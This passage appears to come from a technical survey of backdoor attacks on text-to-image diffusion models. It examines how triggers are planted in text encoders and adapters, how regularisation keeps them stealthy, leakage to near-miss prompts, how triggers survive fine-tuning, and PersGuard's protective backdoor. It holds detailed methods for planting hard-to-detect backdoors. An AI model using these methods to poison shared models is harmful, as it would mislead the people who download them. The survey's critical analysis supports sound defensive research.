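$$r=\frac{1-\cos(\text{clean prompt, original})}{1-\cos(\text{triggered prompt, target})},\qquad \lambda=\lambda_0\big[1+\alpha\tanh(\hat r-1)\big].$$

Here $\hat r$ is a running average of $r$, $\lambda_0$ is the base strength and $\alpha$ (unrelated to LoRA's $\alpha$) sets how far the strength can move from $\lambda_0$. The method keeps $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.5. The penalty gets stronger if clean prompts drift and weaker if the trigger lags.

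Lu and colleagues first attacked the encoder without a style adapter, using three kinds of trigger: a change from active to passive voice (syntactic), lookalike Unicode characters, and a short phrase such as "masterpiece, best quality". They trained each setting with three random seeds and counted an attack as successful when the triggered embedding's cosine similarity to the target was at least 0.85. They also tested encoders on AG News, a collection of news articles, to see whether the results held for prompts unlike those used in training (out-of-distribution prompts), and averaged these results over five seeds.

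| Trigger | EWC strength and matching loss | ASR | Clean cosine | ASR, AG News | Clean cosine, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Fixed, squared error | 98.7% | 0.819 | 73.0% | 0.899 |
| Syntactic | Fixed, cosine | 96.6% | 0.862 | – | – |
| Syntactic | Adaptive, cosine | 97.5% | 0.877 | 73.2% | 0.926 |
| Unicode | Fixed, squared error | 97.4% | 0.818 | 60.7% | 0.850 |
| Unicode | Fixed, cosine | 98.1% | 0.973 | – | – |
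| Unicode | Adaptive, cosine | 98.7% | 0.972 | 61.2% | 0.846 |
| Phrase | Fixed, squared error | 96.5% | 0.779 | 97.8% | 0.969 |
| Phrase | Fixed, cosine | 98.6% | 0.933 | – | – |
| Phrase | Adaptive, cosine | 99.0% | 0.933 | 98.6% | 0.976 |

Fixed EWC did not suppress the trigger in any of these tests. Adaptive EWC preserved clean prompts much better than fixed EWC with squared error, but almost all of the gain came from switching the matching loss to cosine. With cosine loss, the two versions performed nearly the same for the Unicode and phrase triggers, and adaptive EWC was slightly better for the syntactic one. On AG News, adaptive EWC preserved clean prompts better for two of the three triggers, and the two versions had nearly equal attack success rates.

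For the main test, Lu and colleagues trained two LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for an anime style and one for photorealism. Each had rank 16 and was trained for 10,000 steps. They planted a trigger in the text encoder while the adapter was active, so the backdoor was in the encoder and not in the adapter file. They compared both versions of EWC with training on the backdoor loss alone, with output matching alone, and with RAP, a squared penalty that keeps the adapter's outputs or features close to the clean model's. FID and LPIPS compare images generated from clean prompts after the attack with those from the same adapter before it. All figures are averages over five seeds, with ± showing the spread between seeds.

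| Adapter | Method | ASR | Clean cosine | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anime | Backdoor loss only | 1.00 | 0.214 | 417 ± 13 | 0.693 |
| Anime | Output matching | 1.00 | 0.949 | 188 ± 10 | 0.482 |
| Anime | Fixed EWC | 0.00 | 0.957 | 157 ± 17 | 0.399 |
| Anime | RAP | 0.48 ± 0.35 | 0.950 | 178 ± 10 | 0.461 |
| Anime | Adaptive EWC | 1.00 | 0.954 | 185 ± 11 | 0.452 |
| Photoreal | Backdoor loss only | 1.00 | 0.180 | 395 ± 7 | 0.721 |
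| Photoreal | Output matching | 1.00 | 0.958 | 197 ± 8 | 0.526 |
| Photoreal | Fixed EWC | 0.00 | 0.969 | 191 ± 10 | 0.467 |
| Photoreal | RAP | 0.70 ± 0.38 | 0.961 | 196 ± 6 | 0.502 |
| Photoreal | Adaptive EWC | 1.00 | 0.957 | 193 ± 7 | 0.515 |

Output matching alone also reached an ASR of 1.00, with almost the same fidelity as adaptive EWC. Adaptive EWC had slightly lower LPIPS on both adapters, but the FID differences were well within the spread between seeds. An attacker who already uses output matching would therefore gain little from adaptive EWC.

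The two adapters gave similar results on out-of-distribution prompts. Adaptive EWC again had an ASR of 1.00, and fixed EWC again had 0. Adaptive EWC preserved clean embeddings slightly better than output matching (0.901 against 0.882), but the two methods' images differed from the originals by about the same amount (FID of 226 against 229, LPIPS of 0.569 against 0.572). These differences are too small to support Lu and colleagues' claim that adaptive EWC is the only method that keeps the attack working and also behaves well on such prompts.

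None of the methods left ordinary pictures unchanged. Their LPIPS scores, between 0.4 and 0.53, are several times the values of about 0.12 that Lyu and colleagues measured for their adapters. If both studies generated each pair of pictures from the same starting noise, a user who compared the model with the original could easily see a difference. The FID values also look very poor, but a small sample of images may have inflated them.

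### What an ASR of 0 means

In the adapter tests, a triggered prompt counted as a success only if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 to the target, which allows an angle of less than 6 degrees. The earlier tests used a threshold of 0.85, which allows about 32 degrees. A trigger that reached 0.99 on every prompt would therefore have an ASR of 0% in the adapter tests and 100% in the earlier ones.

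In Struppek and colleagues' experiments, triggered prompts had an average similarity of 0.89 to the target at the standard setting, and the resulting pictures matched the target prompt about as well as pictures the clean model generated directly from target prompts. Even at 0.77, the match was nearly as good. Most of these working triggers would probably count as failures by the 0.995 standard. The two studies may have computed the embeddings differently, but the gap between 0.77 and 0.995 is large.

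Other figures in the adapter results also suggest that fixed EWC left the trigger partly formed. The penalty had not frozen the encoder, since the similarity of clean prompts fell to 0.957 on the anime adapter and ordinary pictures changed considerably. The triggered prompts, which the backdoor loss was pulling towards the target, therefore probably moved too. RAP's ASR varied widely between seeds while its clean cosine hardly changed, as we would expect if many triggered prompts were close to the threshold.

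The raw similarities would show whether the suppression was real or just a product of the threshold. Lu and colleagues list the cosine for triggered prompts and a CLIP score for triggered pictures among their metrics, but their results tables include neither. FID and LPIPS cover only clean prompts. The image evidence is a set of example pictures from the anime adapter, in which the target, a monster, appeared with adaptive EWC but not with fixed EWC. These examples suggest that the suppression was real, but they can't show how often some part of the target appeared.

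### Whether the adaptive strength explains the result

With the stated settings, the adaptive strength can vary only within a narrow range. The base strength is 0.09, and $\alpha$ is 0.85 for the syntactic and Unicode triggers. Because $\tanh$ cannot exceed 1, the strength for these triggers is at most $0.09\times1.85\approx0.17$, far below the stated limit of 0.5. When $\hat r=0$, the formula gives 0.03, which the lower limit raises to 0.05. For the phrase trigger, $\alpha$ is 0.70 and the strength ranges from 0.05 to 0.15.

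The adaptive penalty is therefore always at least about 56% as strong as the fixed one, and it is probably stronger by the end of a successful run. On the anime adapter, the final clean cosine was 0.954 and triggered prompts had reached at least 0.995, so $r$ was roughly $0.046/0.005\approx9$ or more. This puts $\lambda$ at its maximum of about 0.17, almost twice the fixed strength that supposedly made the attack impossible.

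A weaker penalty early in training could still have helped the trigger form before the penalty increased. A control for this would keep the strength fixed at 0.05. Lu and colleagues varied the fixed strength for the Unicode trigger and found that the ASR collapsed as the strength increased, while clean-prompt fidelity levelled off. But the adapter results include only one fixed-strength version, so they can't show whether a constant 0.05 would have worked just as well.

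The adapter comparison also changed the matching loss, from squared error in fixed EWC to cosine in adaptive EWC. Without a style adapter, changing the loss mattered far more than adapting the strength. The adapter results do not include a fixed strength with the cosine loss, so fixed EWC could have failed because of its strength, its matching loss or both.

These calculations assume the adapter runs used the settings given for the three trigger types. Lu and colleagues say that the base strength applies to both versions of EWC unless they state otherwise, but they list no separate settings for the adapter runs and don't say which trigger type those runs used. Some results suggest the runs differed. Training on the backdoor loss alone reduced the clean cosine to about 0.2 with adapters but only to about 0.8 without them. A higher learning rate, longer training or a different way of measuring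 the embeddings could explain this.

As Lu and colleagues define them, the Fisher weights would all be zero, and the EWC penalty would vanish at any strength. They compute them from the gradient of $1-\cos(S(c),T(c))$, where $S$ is the trainable encoder, $T$ is the frozen one and $c$ is a clean prompt. They take this gradient at the clean weights, where $S$ and $T$ are identical, so the cosine is 1, the loss is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. The actual code may work differently, for example because random dropout makes the two encoders' outputs differ. But without knowing how large the Fisher weights were, we can't tell whether 0.09 was a strong penalty or a weak one.

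The study is good evidence that one version of fixed EWC consistently failed, across five seeds, to plant an accurate trigger on two style adapters, but weak evidence that fixed EWC generally prevents such triggers or that an attacker needs an adaptive strength to plant them. Running fixed EWC with the cosine loss at 0.09 and at 0.05 on each adapter would help a lot.

### What each penalty protects

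Output matching protects the kinds of prompts the trainer samples, and usually similar prompts too. A trainer can also add prompts that need special protection. When Zhai and colleagues used "I love diffusion" as a trigger, parts of the phrase also set off the backdoor, and they fixed this by adding prompts containing those parts to the regularisation term.

The average over a large sample can hide damage to a small group of prompts. According to *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, backdoors in text encoders also distort the meaning of prompts without the trigger. The distortion centres on the target and spreads to related meanings. If the target is a dog, a random sample of captions may contain few about dogs, so the clean similarity could be 0.98 even if prompts about dogs changed noticeably. The trainer could reduce this risk by sampling more captions about dogs.

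EWC doesn't compare outputs during training, but it still depends on a sample of prompts, which is used to compute the Fisher weights. In the two-weight example, EWC pushed nearly all of the change into weight B, which had little effect on the sampled behaviour. A rare kind of prompt that relies on B would get almost no protection. The penalty also assumes that the model's weights stay close to their old values, since the Fisher weights describe only the effect of small changes.

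EWC can also block harmless changes. Suppose the output for clean prompts depends on the sum of two weight changes, $a+b$, while the trigger depends on their difference, $a-b$. Setting $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$ plants the trigger completely and leaves the output for clean prompts unchanged. Output matching does not penalise this, but EWC penalises the change in each weight separately, since both have a Fisher value of 1. With the new loss $\tfrac12(1-a+b)^2$, the trigger reaches 67% of its full strength at $\lambda=1$ and only 17% at $\lambda=10$.

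The full Fisher matrix would show that the two changes cancel out, but EWC uses only its diagonal to keep the computation manageable. This may partly explain why output matching alone reached an ASR of 1.00 on the style adapters while fixed EWC had 0. A strong EWC penalty can therefore also weaken a trigger that would not have affected any ordinary prompt.

All the evidence on EWC comes from text encoders, whereas DreamBooth normally plants its trigger in the denoiser. BadT2I shows that output matching can preserve ordinary behaviour in the denoiser too, but its attack trained for 2,000 to 8,000 steps on pictures from a large public collection. A DreamBooth attack with five photographs and a few hundred steps would give EWC and output matching much less time to correct early damage.

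## Prompts that set off the trigger by accident

A backdoor trained on the caption "beautiful car" can affect other prompts in three ways. The trigger may work inside new sentences, such as "a beautiful car in the snow". The target may also appear for a fragment or a paraphrase of the trigger, such as "beautiful" or "lovely car". Unrelated prompts, such as "a photo of a clock", may produce damaged pictures.

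An attacker who wants strangers to see the target needs the trigger to work in new sentences, because the attacker doesn't know what those people will write. Two other effects make the backdoor easier to notice. Someone who types "lovely car" and gets a dog has found the backdoor without knowing the trigger, and bad pictures of clocks give people a reason to stop using the model. Regularisation can reduce one of these effects without changing another, so a single leakage figure can be misleading.

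### New sentences around the trigger

Huang and colleagues describe a pet owner who asks for a dog "standing on the beautiful lawn" without knowing that "beautiful lawn" is a trigger. They also show sample images from a Textual Inversion backdoor in which "[V] fridge" produces a backpack. The trigger also worked in longer prompts that placed the fridge on a river or in a room, and in one that asked for an oil painting, but they give no success rate for these prompts.

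Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, report figures for a different kind of attack. Their trigger is a pair of ordinary words, and it changes a detail the prompt leaves open. For example, when a prompt contains both "Einstein" and "writing", the model draws Einstein in a top hat. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL with 400 poisoned pictures per trigger, far more than personalisation uses.

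The target appeared in about 94% of pictures, averaged over six triggers, when each trigger was tested with one short prompt and 1,000 random seeds. The average fell to 63% with 300 varied prompts per trigger and 20 pictures per prompt. The rate for Einstein's hat fell from 74% to 47%. An ASR measured on a single sentence, as in Huang and colleagues' main experiment, may therefore be much higher than the rate in real use.

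### Ordinary prompts after each attack

Huang and colleagues tested ten backdoored models per method on plain prompts for seven kinds of object. Accuracy is the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the right object, and FID measures how much the pictures differ from the clean model's. The table gives averages over the backdoored models.

| Prompt | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, Textual Inversion | Accuracy, DreamBooth | FID, clean | FID, Textual Inversion | FID, DreamBooth |
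|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 82.3 |
| Bowl | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 77.2 |
| Can | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 16.2 | 16.8 | 79.7 |
| Clock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 66.5 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 74.8 |
| Car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 85.0 |
| Fridge | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 95.0 |

Textual Inversion does not change how the model responds to prompts without the new token, so on these prompts its ten models differ from the clean model only through random sampling. For any one object, FID varied by less than two points between the ten models, which shows how much it varies by chance. The average FIDs for DreamBooth are 60 to 88 points higher than the clean model's, so chance cannot explain the difference.

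The DreamBooth models differed widely, which the averages don't show. The model that linked "[V] fridge" to the dog drew the right object in at most 5% of pictures for every test prompt. The model that linked the same trigger to the berry bowl drew clocks correctly in 85% of pictures and dogs in 82%, but fridges in only 2%. Both models had an ASR of 100%, so a DreamBooth trigger can work reliably without damaging everything else the model draws. Each model was trained only once, so we can't tell whether the difference came from the targets or from chance.

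We can't tell from accuracy or FID what the wrong pictures showed. If "a photo of a clock" produced the target dog, the word "clock" had become an accidental trigger. If it produced a shapeless blur, the model was damaged, but no one could identify the target from the picture. Comparing the wrong pictures with the attacker's training photographs would distinguish these cases.

Part of a trigger phrase can expose a DreamBooth backdoor too. In Huang and colleagues' sample pictures, the trigger "beautiful car" changed what the model generated for both "beautiful" and "car", while "[V] car" mostly changed what it generated for "[V]". The change to "beautiful" is much more likely to expose the backdoor than the change to "[V]", because people use "beautiful" in prompts about houses, gardens and faces.

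### Distortion around the target

Backdoors in text encoders do the most damage to prompts close to the target, and *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* measures this damage. Its main experiments use Struppek and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a character as the trigger and the black-and-white style as the target. After the attack, the model was worse at producing the target style when users asked for it directly. For example, the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", which doesn't contain the trigger, produced a colour picture.

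The study measures the change in a prompt $x$ with a semantic drift score:

$$\text{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{bd}}(x)\big).$$

Here $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{bd}}(x)$ are the prompt's embeddings from the clean and backdoored encoders. A score of zero means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Struppek and colleagues had already measured the same cosine on ordinary captions, but this study measures it on prompts close to the target. The study combines 20 subjects with six phrases, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo", to make 120 related prompts. Another 120 control prompts use neutral phrases such as "close-up photo".

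The average drift of the related prompts was 9.43 times that of the controls for the black-and-white target, 3.17 times for a blurry style and 1.50 times for a dog. Even a ninefold difference could be too small to notice if the controls barely drifted, so the study also generated pictures from the clean and backdoored models with the same random seeds and compared their CLIP scores.

For the black-and-white target, the CLIP score of the related prompts fell by up to 0.10, or 33.4%, while the change for the controls stayed near zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant ($t=-3.61$, $p<0.001$). For the dog target, the two groups did not differ significantly ($t=0.21$, $p=0.83$).

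The study argues that the dog backdoor still seriously damaged the worst-affected prompts, but its figures give little support for this. At the 5% quantile, the CLIP score fell by 0.026 for related prompts and 0.023 for controls. At the 1% quantile, the controls did slightly worse. If each group had 120 prompts, as in the style tests, the bottom 5% would be only six prompts.

The effects of object targets sometimes spread to other prompts. The study also reproduced Nightshade, a poisoning attack, using 100 mislabelled pictures of pets to teach the model to draw cats for "dog". Prompts about cats then drifted more than the controls, and their pictures matched the text less well. This attack is closer to personalisation with mismatched captions because it trains on pictures.

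### How the distortion spreads

The study's explanation starts with the conflict between the attack's backdoor loss and its utility loss. The utility loss keeps the target's embedding nearly in place, but the encoder has to place the embeddings of all the triggered captions around it, which shifts the embeddings of nearby prompts.

Let $x_0$ be the target prompt, $\delta$ a small change in its meaning and $\Delta f=f_{\text{bd}}-f_{\text{clean}}$ the drift. Then

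$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J\delta .$$

The matrix $J$ describes how quickly the drift changes as the meaning changes. If the target barely moves, the first term is small and $J$ determines how its neighbours drift.

To estimate the size of this effect, the study divides the difference in drift between two neighbouring prompts by the distance between their clean embeddings. For example, if the clean embeddings of "a grayscale photo of a cat" and "a monochrome photo of a cat" are 0.2 apart and their drifts differ by 0.1, the ratio is 0.5. The measured ratios were higher around black-and-white prompts than around controls, and the changes were more concentrated along a few main directions.

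This concentration could explain why styles degraded more than the dog. The model may represent "black and white" with much the same direction whether the subject is a cat, a car or a house, so a change along that direction would affect all of these prompts. The study suggests that objects occupy more compact regions, where damage spreads less.

The equation holds approximately for any smooth change to an encoder, so the evidence for this account comes from the measurements. They show that the distortion is concentrated near the target, but not that the conflict between the two losses caused it. Repeating the measurements without the part of the loss that protects ordinary prompts would test whether it did.

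A broad test can miss this damage. If 1% of the test captions are for black-and-white pictures and the CLIP score for each drops by 0.10, the overall average falls by only 0.001.

The study also tested a Textual Inversion backdoor and found almost no change in CLIP scores, apart from a few drops. These drops are unexpected because the frozen model should produce identical pictures from the same prompt and starting noise, so they may come from the test procedure rather than the backdoor. The study did not test attacks on the denoiser, so we can't use its drift figures to infer how DreamBooth's damage spreads.

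### When half the trigger is enough

A backdoor can also change the images generated from prompts close to the trigger. With MasqLoRA, for instance, Lyu and colleagues found that too strong a contrastive loss made plain "car" prompts produce cats.

Naseh and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of leakage by adding clean training pictures whose captions contain only one of the two trigger words. If the trigger is "Einstein" and "writing" together, the model is also trained on normal pictures with captions that mention "Einstein" but not "writing", and the reverse. These pictures have the same purpose as DreamBooth's class images, but they cover both halves of the trigger.

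They did not fully stop the leakage. In all six tests, prompts with only one of the two words produced the target more often than they did in the clean model, by between 2 and 34 percentage points. For Einstein's hat, the rate rose from 6.6% to 9.9%. The largest increase was for "professor" and "cinematic", a pair meant to make the professor a woman. The rate rose from 15.3% to 48.8% with only one of these words, and was 68.5% with both. The one-word rates are averages over the two words, so one word may account for most of the leakage.

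The CLIP score barely reflected this leakage. For the one-word professor prompts, it was 21.1 in the backdoored model and 21.2 in the clean one. The score measures how well a picture fits its prompt, and a picture of a female professor fits the prompt "professor". A trigger that turns a car into a dog would be easier to detect with this score.

### Training on incomplete triggers

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* presents SemBD, an attack whose trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. In one example, any sentence about a cat in a yard chasing a butterfly produces an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. Training used 11 versions of the sentence, and in testing, all 100 new paraphrases triggered the backdoor. Because the attack is meant to work on paraphrases, the accidental triggers are sentences that leave out part of the meaning, such as the yard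 or the chase. SemBD includes a regularisation term designed for these incomplete triggers.

SemBD trains only the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn text vectors into the keys and values of cross-attention. Its backdoor loss trains them to give the trigger the same keys and values that the clean matrices give the target prompt. The regularisation term uses fragments of the trigger sentences, such as "the cat in the yard":

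$$L_{\text{reg}}=\sum_j\left(\alpha_k\left\|W_kc_j-W_k^{\text{clean}}c_j\right\|_2^2+\alpha_v\left\|W_vc_j-W_v^{\text{clean}}c_j\right\|_2^2\right).$$

Here $c_j$ is the text encoder's output for fragment $j$, and $\alpha_k$ and $\alpha_v$ are the weights of the keys and values. The term penalises any difference between the trained and clean models' responses to the fragment. The total loss is $L_{\text{backdoor}}+\lambda_{\text{reg}}L_{\text{reg}}$. Short and long fragments are sampled in different proportions during training, so that one-word fragments don't get too much weight and nearly complete ones too little.

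This is a form of output matching, applied inside the denoiser to a chosen set of prompts. Zhai and colleagues had used the same idea on a smaller scale when parts of "I love diffusion" set off their backdoor. SemBD's results show how the effect changes with the weight of the term. The false trigger rate is the share of incomplete triggers that produce the target.

| Weight $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ | ASR, SD 1.5 | ASR, SDXL | False trigger rate, SD 1.5 | False trigger rate, SDXL |
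|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 77.78% | 80.85% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 27.93% | 29.79% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 12.16% | 13.98% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 3.04% | 5.72% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 93.55% | 7.29% | 1.82% |
| 0.7 | 94.04% | 94.90% | 1.22% | 3.65% |
| 0.9 | 98.00% | 72.56% | 1.22% | 10.33% |
| 1.0 | 95.86% | 84.74% | 0.30% | 10.03% |

Without the regularisation term, about 80% of incomplete triggers activated the backdoor. A weight of 0.5 prevented nearly all of these activations and left the ASR at 100% on both models. Higher weights made the trigger less reliable, particularly on SDXL, where the false trigger rate also rose again to about 10%. The results do not change smoothly with the weight, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance in training, but the fall from about 80% to single figures is much too large to be.

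The low rates at 0.5 may still be underestimates, because the test prompts came from the same kind of fragments as the training set. A second test used new sentences, each with part of the meaning removed or changed.

| Change to the trigger | Example | False trigger rate, SD 1.5 | False trigger rate, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject | "In the yard, the small butterfly quickly flies off" | 7.0% | 37.8% |
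| No action | "The cat near the backyard is with a tiny butterfly" | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| No object | "That kitty moved across the yard" | 3.0% | 0% |
| No scene | "A cat suddenly chased the small butterfly" | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts missing | "A kitty is in the garden" | 0% | 2.0% |
| Similar meaning | "A dog in the yard chased a butterfly" | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | "A red and white jet flying with some white clouds" | 0% | 0% |

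Prompts missing one part of the trigger still set it off about 11% of the time on average on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 20% on SDXL, more than three times the rates for the training-style fragments. Anyone might write such a prompt, for example by asking for a cat chasing a butterfly without mentioning a yard. The regularised trigger is far more specific than the unregularised one, but innocent users could still set it off.

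In the study, less similar prompts generally activated the backdoor less often, but similarity alone is a poor predictor. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, sentences without the scene had an average CLIP similarity of 0.73 to the full trigger and a false trigger rate of 17.8%, while those without the object had an average similarity of 0.72 and a rate of only 3.0%. A test set therefore needs to vary each part of the trigger separately.

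### Why near misses restrict a trigger

DreamBooth's class images preserve the model's output for the class prompt, such as "car". In the linear example for the prior preservation loss, keeping the output for "car" fixed shifted the whole effect of "[V] car" onto "[V]", which then had that effect with any noun. More pictures of cars would not prevent this, because none of their captions contains "[V]".

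A near miss such as "[V]" alone adds the missing constraint. Let $h_c$ and $h_V$ be the text vectors for "car" and "[V]", and suppose for a moment that the vector for "[V] car" is simply their sum. If a change $\Delta W$ has no effect on either word, then

$$\Delta W(h_V+h_c)=\Delta Wh_V+\Delta Wh_c=0 .$$

When neither word has an effect on its own, the trigger can work only if the phrase's vector has a part that neither word's vector has. A real text encoder can supply that part because it processes the words together. Training on near misses, which contain only one of the words, makes the backdoor depend on that part, so the trigger needs both words.

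This makes the trigger more specific but harder to plant. In the earlier example, a full-strength trigger needed a weight change of size 1 with no protection and about 2.3 with "car" held fixed. Suppose the part that belongs only to the full phrase has length 0.2 and is perpendicular to the vectors of both words. With both words held fixed, a full-strength trigger then needs a change of size $1/0.2=5$.

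The same conflict could explain why a high regularisation weight reduced SemBD's ASR. CLIP's text encoder processes a sentence from left to right, so the vectors for "the cat in the yard" are the same whether or not "chased a butterfly" follows. The backdoor loss trains the model to change its response to these vectors, while the regularisation term trains it to keep that response the same. As the weight rises, the backdoor has to depend more on the later words.

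A trainer could in principle get a similar effect by generating clean images for captions such as "[V] house" and "beautiful garden" and adding them to the prior preservation loss. Naseh and colleagues used a version of this, with clean images for single words. Matching keys and values takes less work because it needs only text, and it also works for fragments like "yard chased a" that don't describe an image.

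SemBD trains the cross-attention matrices directly, so its results don't show how well near misses would work in a DreamBooth run of a few hundred steps. Near misses also cover only prompts that resemble the trigger. They would not directly protect "clock", or the plain word "dog" when a dog is the target, so those prompts would still need output matching.

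## What happens to a trigger after the model is shared

A person who downloads a backdoored model may train it again before using it. Huang and colleagues describe a pet owner who personalises a backdoored public model with photographs of the pet, using the identifier "[V] dog". Whether the attacker's trigger still works afterwards depends on which weights the new training changes and how closely the new captions resemble the trigger.

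If the owner uses Textual Inversion, the trigger survives completely, because that method leaves the model frozen.

If the trigger is in a LoRA adapter, unloading the adapter removes it. Loading more adapters on top only partly weakens it. When Lyu and colleagues stacked backdoored style adapters, the attack success rate fell from 81.4% with one adapter to 65.5% with four, a larger drop than for their object adapters.

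DreamBooth and LoRA training change how the model responds to many prompts, so they can damage a trigger by accident.

### Further training on ordinary pictures

Zhai and colleagues tested this with BadT2I, their denoiser attack that uses output matching to preserve the model's behaviour on normal prompts. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 4,000 steps to add a small landscape picture to the corner of an image when the prompt began with a zero-width space. They then fine-tuned the model for up to 10,000 more steps on captioned pictures from a large public collection.

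After ordinary fine-tuning, the trigger still largely worked. The mean squared error between the corner of the generated pictures and the planted landscape was 0.068, which Zhai and colleagues consider low. They don't report an attack success rate (ASR) after this fine-tuning. In their main experiment, with 2,000 steps of backdoor training and no further training, the ASR for the same landscape was 97.8%. The average error can't replace an ASR, because the same average could result from a slightly faded landscape in every picture or from a perfect one in most pictures and none in the rest.

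In another test, the model was fine-tuned on normal pictures with the trigger inserted into some of the captions. The backdoor weakened gradually when the trigger was at a random position, but when it was at the start, where the attack had put it, the error quickly rose to the level of a model without a backdoor.

The difference makes sense because training mostly changes the response to prompts like those in the training captions. Almost no ordinary caption contains a zero-width space, so 10,000 steps of normal training included little that would change the model's response to one. A trigger made of common words would probably be less durable. If the trigger is "beautiful car" and the user trains on captioned pictures of cars, many captions will resemble the trigger and some may contain it.

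Zhai and colleagues ran this test only on the trigger that adds a corner picture, the easiest of BadT2I's targets to plant, and not on those that replace an object or change the style.

*Awakening the Hydra* (2026), which plants backdoors for several concepts in one image model, similarly found that fine-tuning weakened its triggers gradually. LoRA training weakened them less than training all the weights.

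In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) found that LoRA training on clean data is also notably poor at removing backdoors from language models. They attribute this to updates that are too small compared with the original weights and point in the wrong directions, not to low rank itself.

### When the user trains on the trigger phrase

Many people who use DreamBooth copy the same identifier, "sks", from public code. If an attacker uses "sks dog" as the trigger, a user may unknowingly train the model to associate that exact phrase with something else.

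Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PersGuard*, tested several published attacks in this situation. Each attack first linked the identifier to a target. A simulated user then ran 50 steps of DreamBooth with the same identifier and photographs of a particular subject. The table gives the DINO similarity of the resulting pictures to the user's photographs and to the attack's target.

| Model before the user's training | Similarity to the user's subject | Similarity to the target |
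|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.837 | 0.211 |
| BadT2I, corner picture | 0.804 | 0.588 |
| BadT2I, object | 0.658 | 0.624 |
| BadT2I, style | 0.796 | 0.512 |
| Huang and colleagues' personalisation attack | 0.811 | 0.440 |
| EvilEdit | 0.774 | 0.533 |

With most of the attacks, the user got nearly as good a likeness as with a clean model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the user's training effectively erased the backdoors. That conclusion is too strong for BadT2I's object trigger, which still lowered the likeness from 0.837 to 0.658. The similarity to the target also stayed above the clean model's value in every case. But the attacks had different kinds of target and there is only one clean-model figure to compare them with, so the last column doesn't measure how much of each trigger remained.

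BadT2I's corner picture largely survived 10,000 steps in one study and had little effect on the likeness after 50 steps in the other. The number of steps matters less than the captions. The user in Liu and colleagues' study trained on the trigger phrase itself, as Zhai and colleagues did in the run that quickly removed the backdoor. Neither result shows what happens when the trigger is "beautiful car" and the user trains on "[V] dog", which is the more common situation for a victim who doesn't know the trigger.

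### A trigger that blocks personalisation

PersGuard is a protective backdoor designed to survive the user's training. A company that publishes an image model could plant a trigger in it before release to stop strangers from making fake pictures of a particular dog or, more realistically, a particular face. Anyone who later runs DreamBooth on the protected photographs of the dog would get pictures of a rabbit instead. Someone who personalises the model with a different dog should get normal results.

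Liu and colleagues built three versions. One adds a warning symbol to the picture, one removes the subject and leaves only the background, and one replaces the subject with something else, such as the rabbit. The last version uses these three losses:

$$L_{\text{behaviour}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(y_{\text{id}})\big)-\hat\epsilon\big(z_t,t,\tau(y_{\text{target}})\big)\right\|_2^2\right],$$

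$$L_{\text{prior}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(y_c)\big)-\hat\epsilon\big(z_t,t,\tau(y_c)\big)\right\|_2^2\right],$$

$$L_{\text{retention}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(y_{\text{train}})\big)-\epsilon\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the frozen clean denoiser. The behaviour loss plants the trigger by training the model to make the same prediction for a prompt with the identifier, $y_{\text{id}}$ (such as "a [V] dog on a beach"), as the clean model would make for $y_{\text{target}}$ ("a rabbit on a beach").

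The second loss protects the model's output for the plain class prompt $y_c$, such as "a dog on a beach". It applies output matching to class prompts, although Liu and colleagues call it a prior preservation loss.

The new part is the retention loss, which is the first term of DreamBooth's loss, computed on the protected photographs with the caption $y_{\text{train}}$ that the company expects a user to write. By minimising it, the company does some of the user's training in advance. When the user later trains on the same photographs, the model already predicts the noise added to them fairly well, so the errors are small, the weights barely move and the trigger survives.

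The total loss is $L_{\text{behaviour}}+0.5\,L_{\text{prior}}+0.1\,L_{\text{retention}}$. The company trains the denoiser and text encoder for 300 steps, and the user then trains both for 50.

The behaviour loss trains the model to draw a rabbit for "[V] dog", while the retention loss trains it to draw the dog. The two can coexist because they use different noisy pictures. When a latent contains only a little noise, it still shows whether the picture is of a dog or a rabbit, and the model can predict accordingly. At the noisiest steps, the model has to rely on the caption. If it treated the two captions alike, the best compromise under these weights would be $1/(1+0.1)\approx91\%$ of the way to the rabbit. A new picture starts from pure noise, so its overall layout would usually become that of a rabbit.

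This explanation is an inference from the losses. If it is right, enough training should eventually break the protection, because the model still makes large errors on the protected photographs at the noisiest timesteps, and the user's training keeps correcting it back towards the dog.

### How well PersGuard works

In the main test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version that replaces the subject reduced similarity to the protected subject from 0.837 to 0.298. When users trained on a different subject of the same class, similarity to their own subject was 0.783, compared with 0.745 for the clean model. With the same caption and number of steps, the result depended on the photographs, as expected if the retention loss works as intended.

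The warning-symbol version was less selective. It reduced the likeness from 0.745 to 0.538 for users with a different subject of the same class, so it would also spoil results for people who had done nothing wrong.

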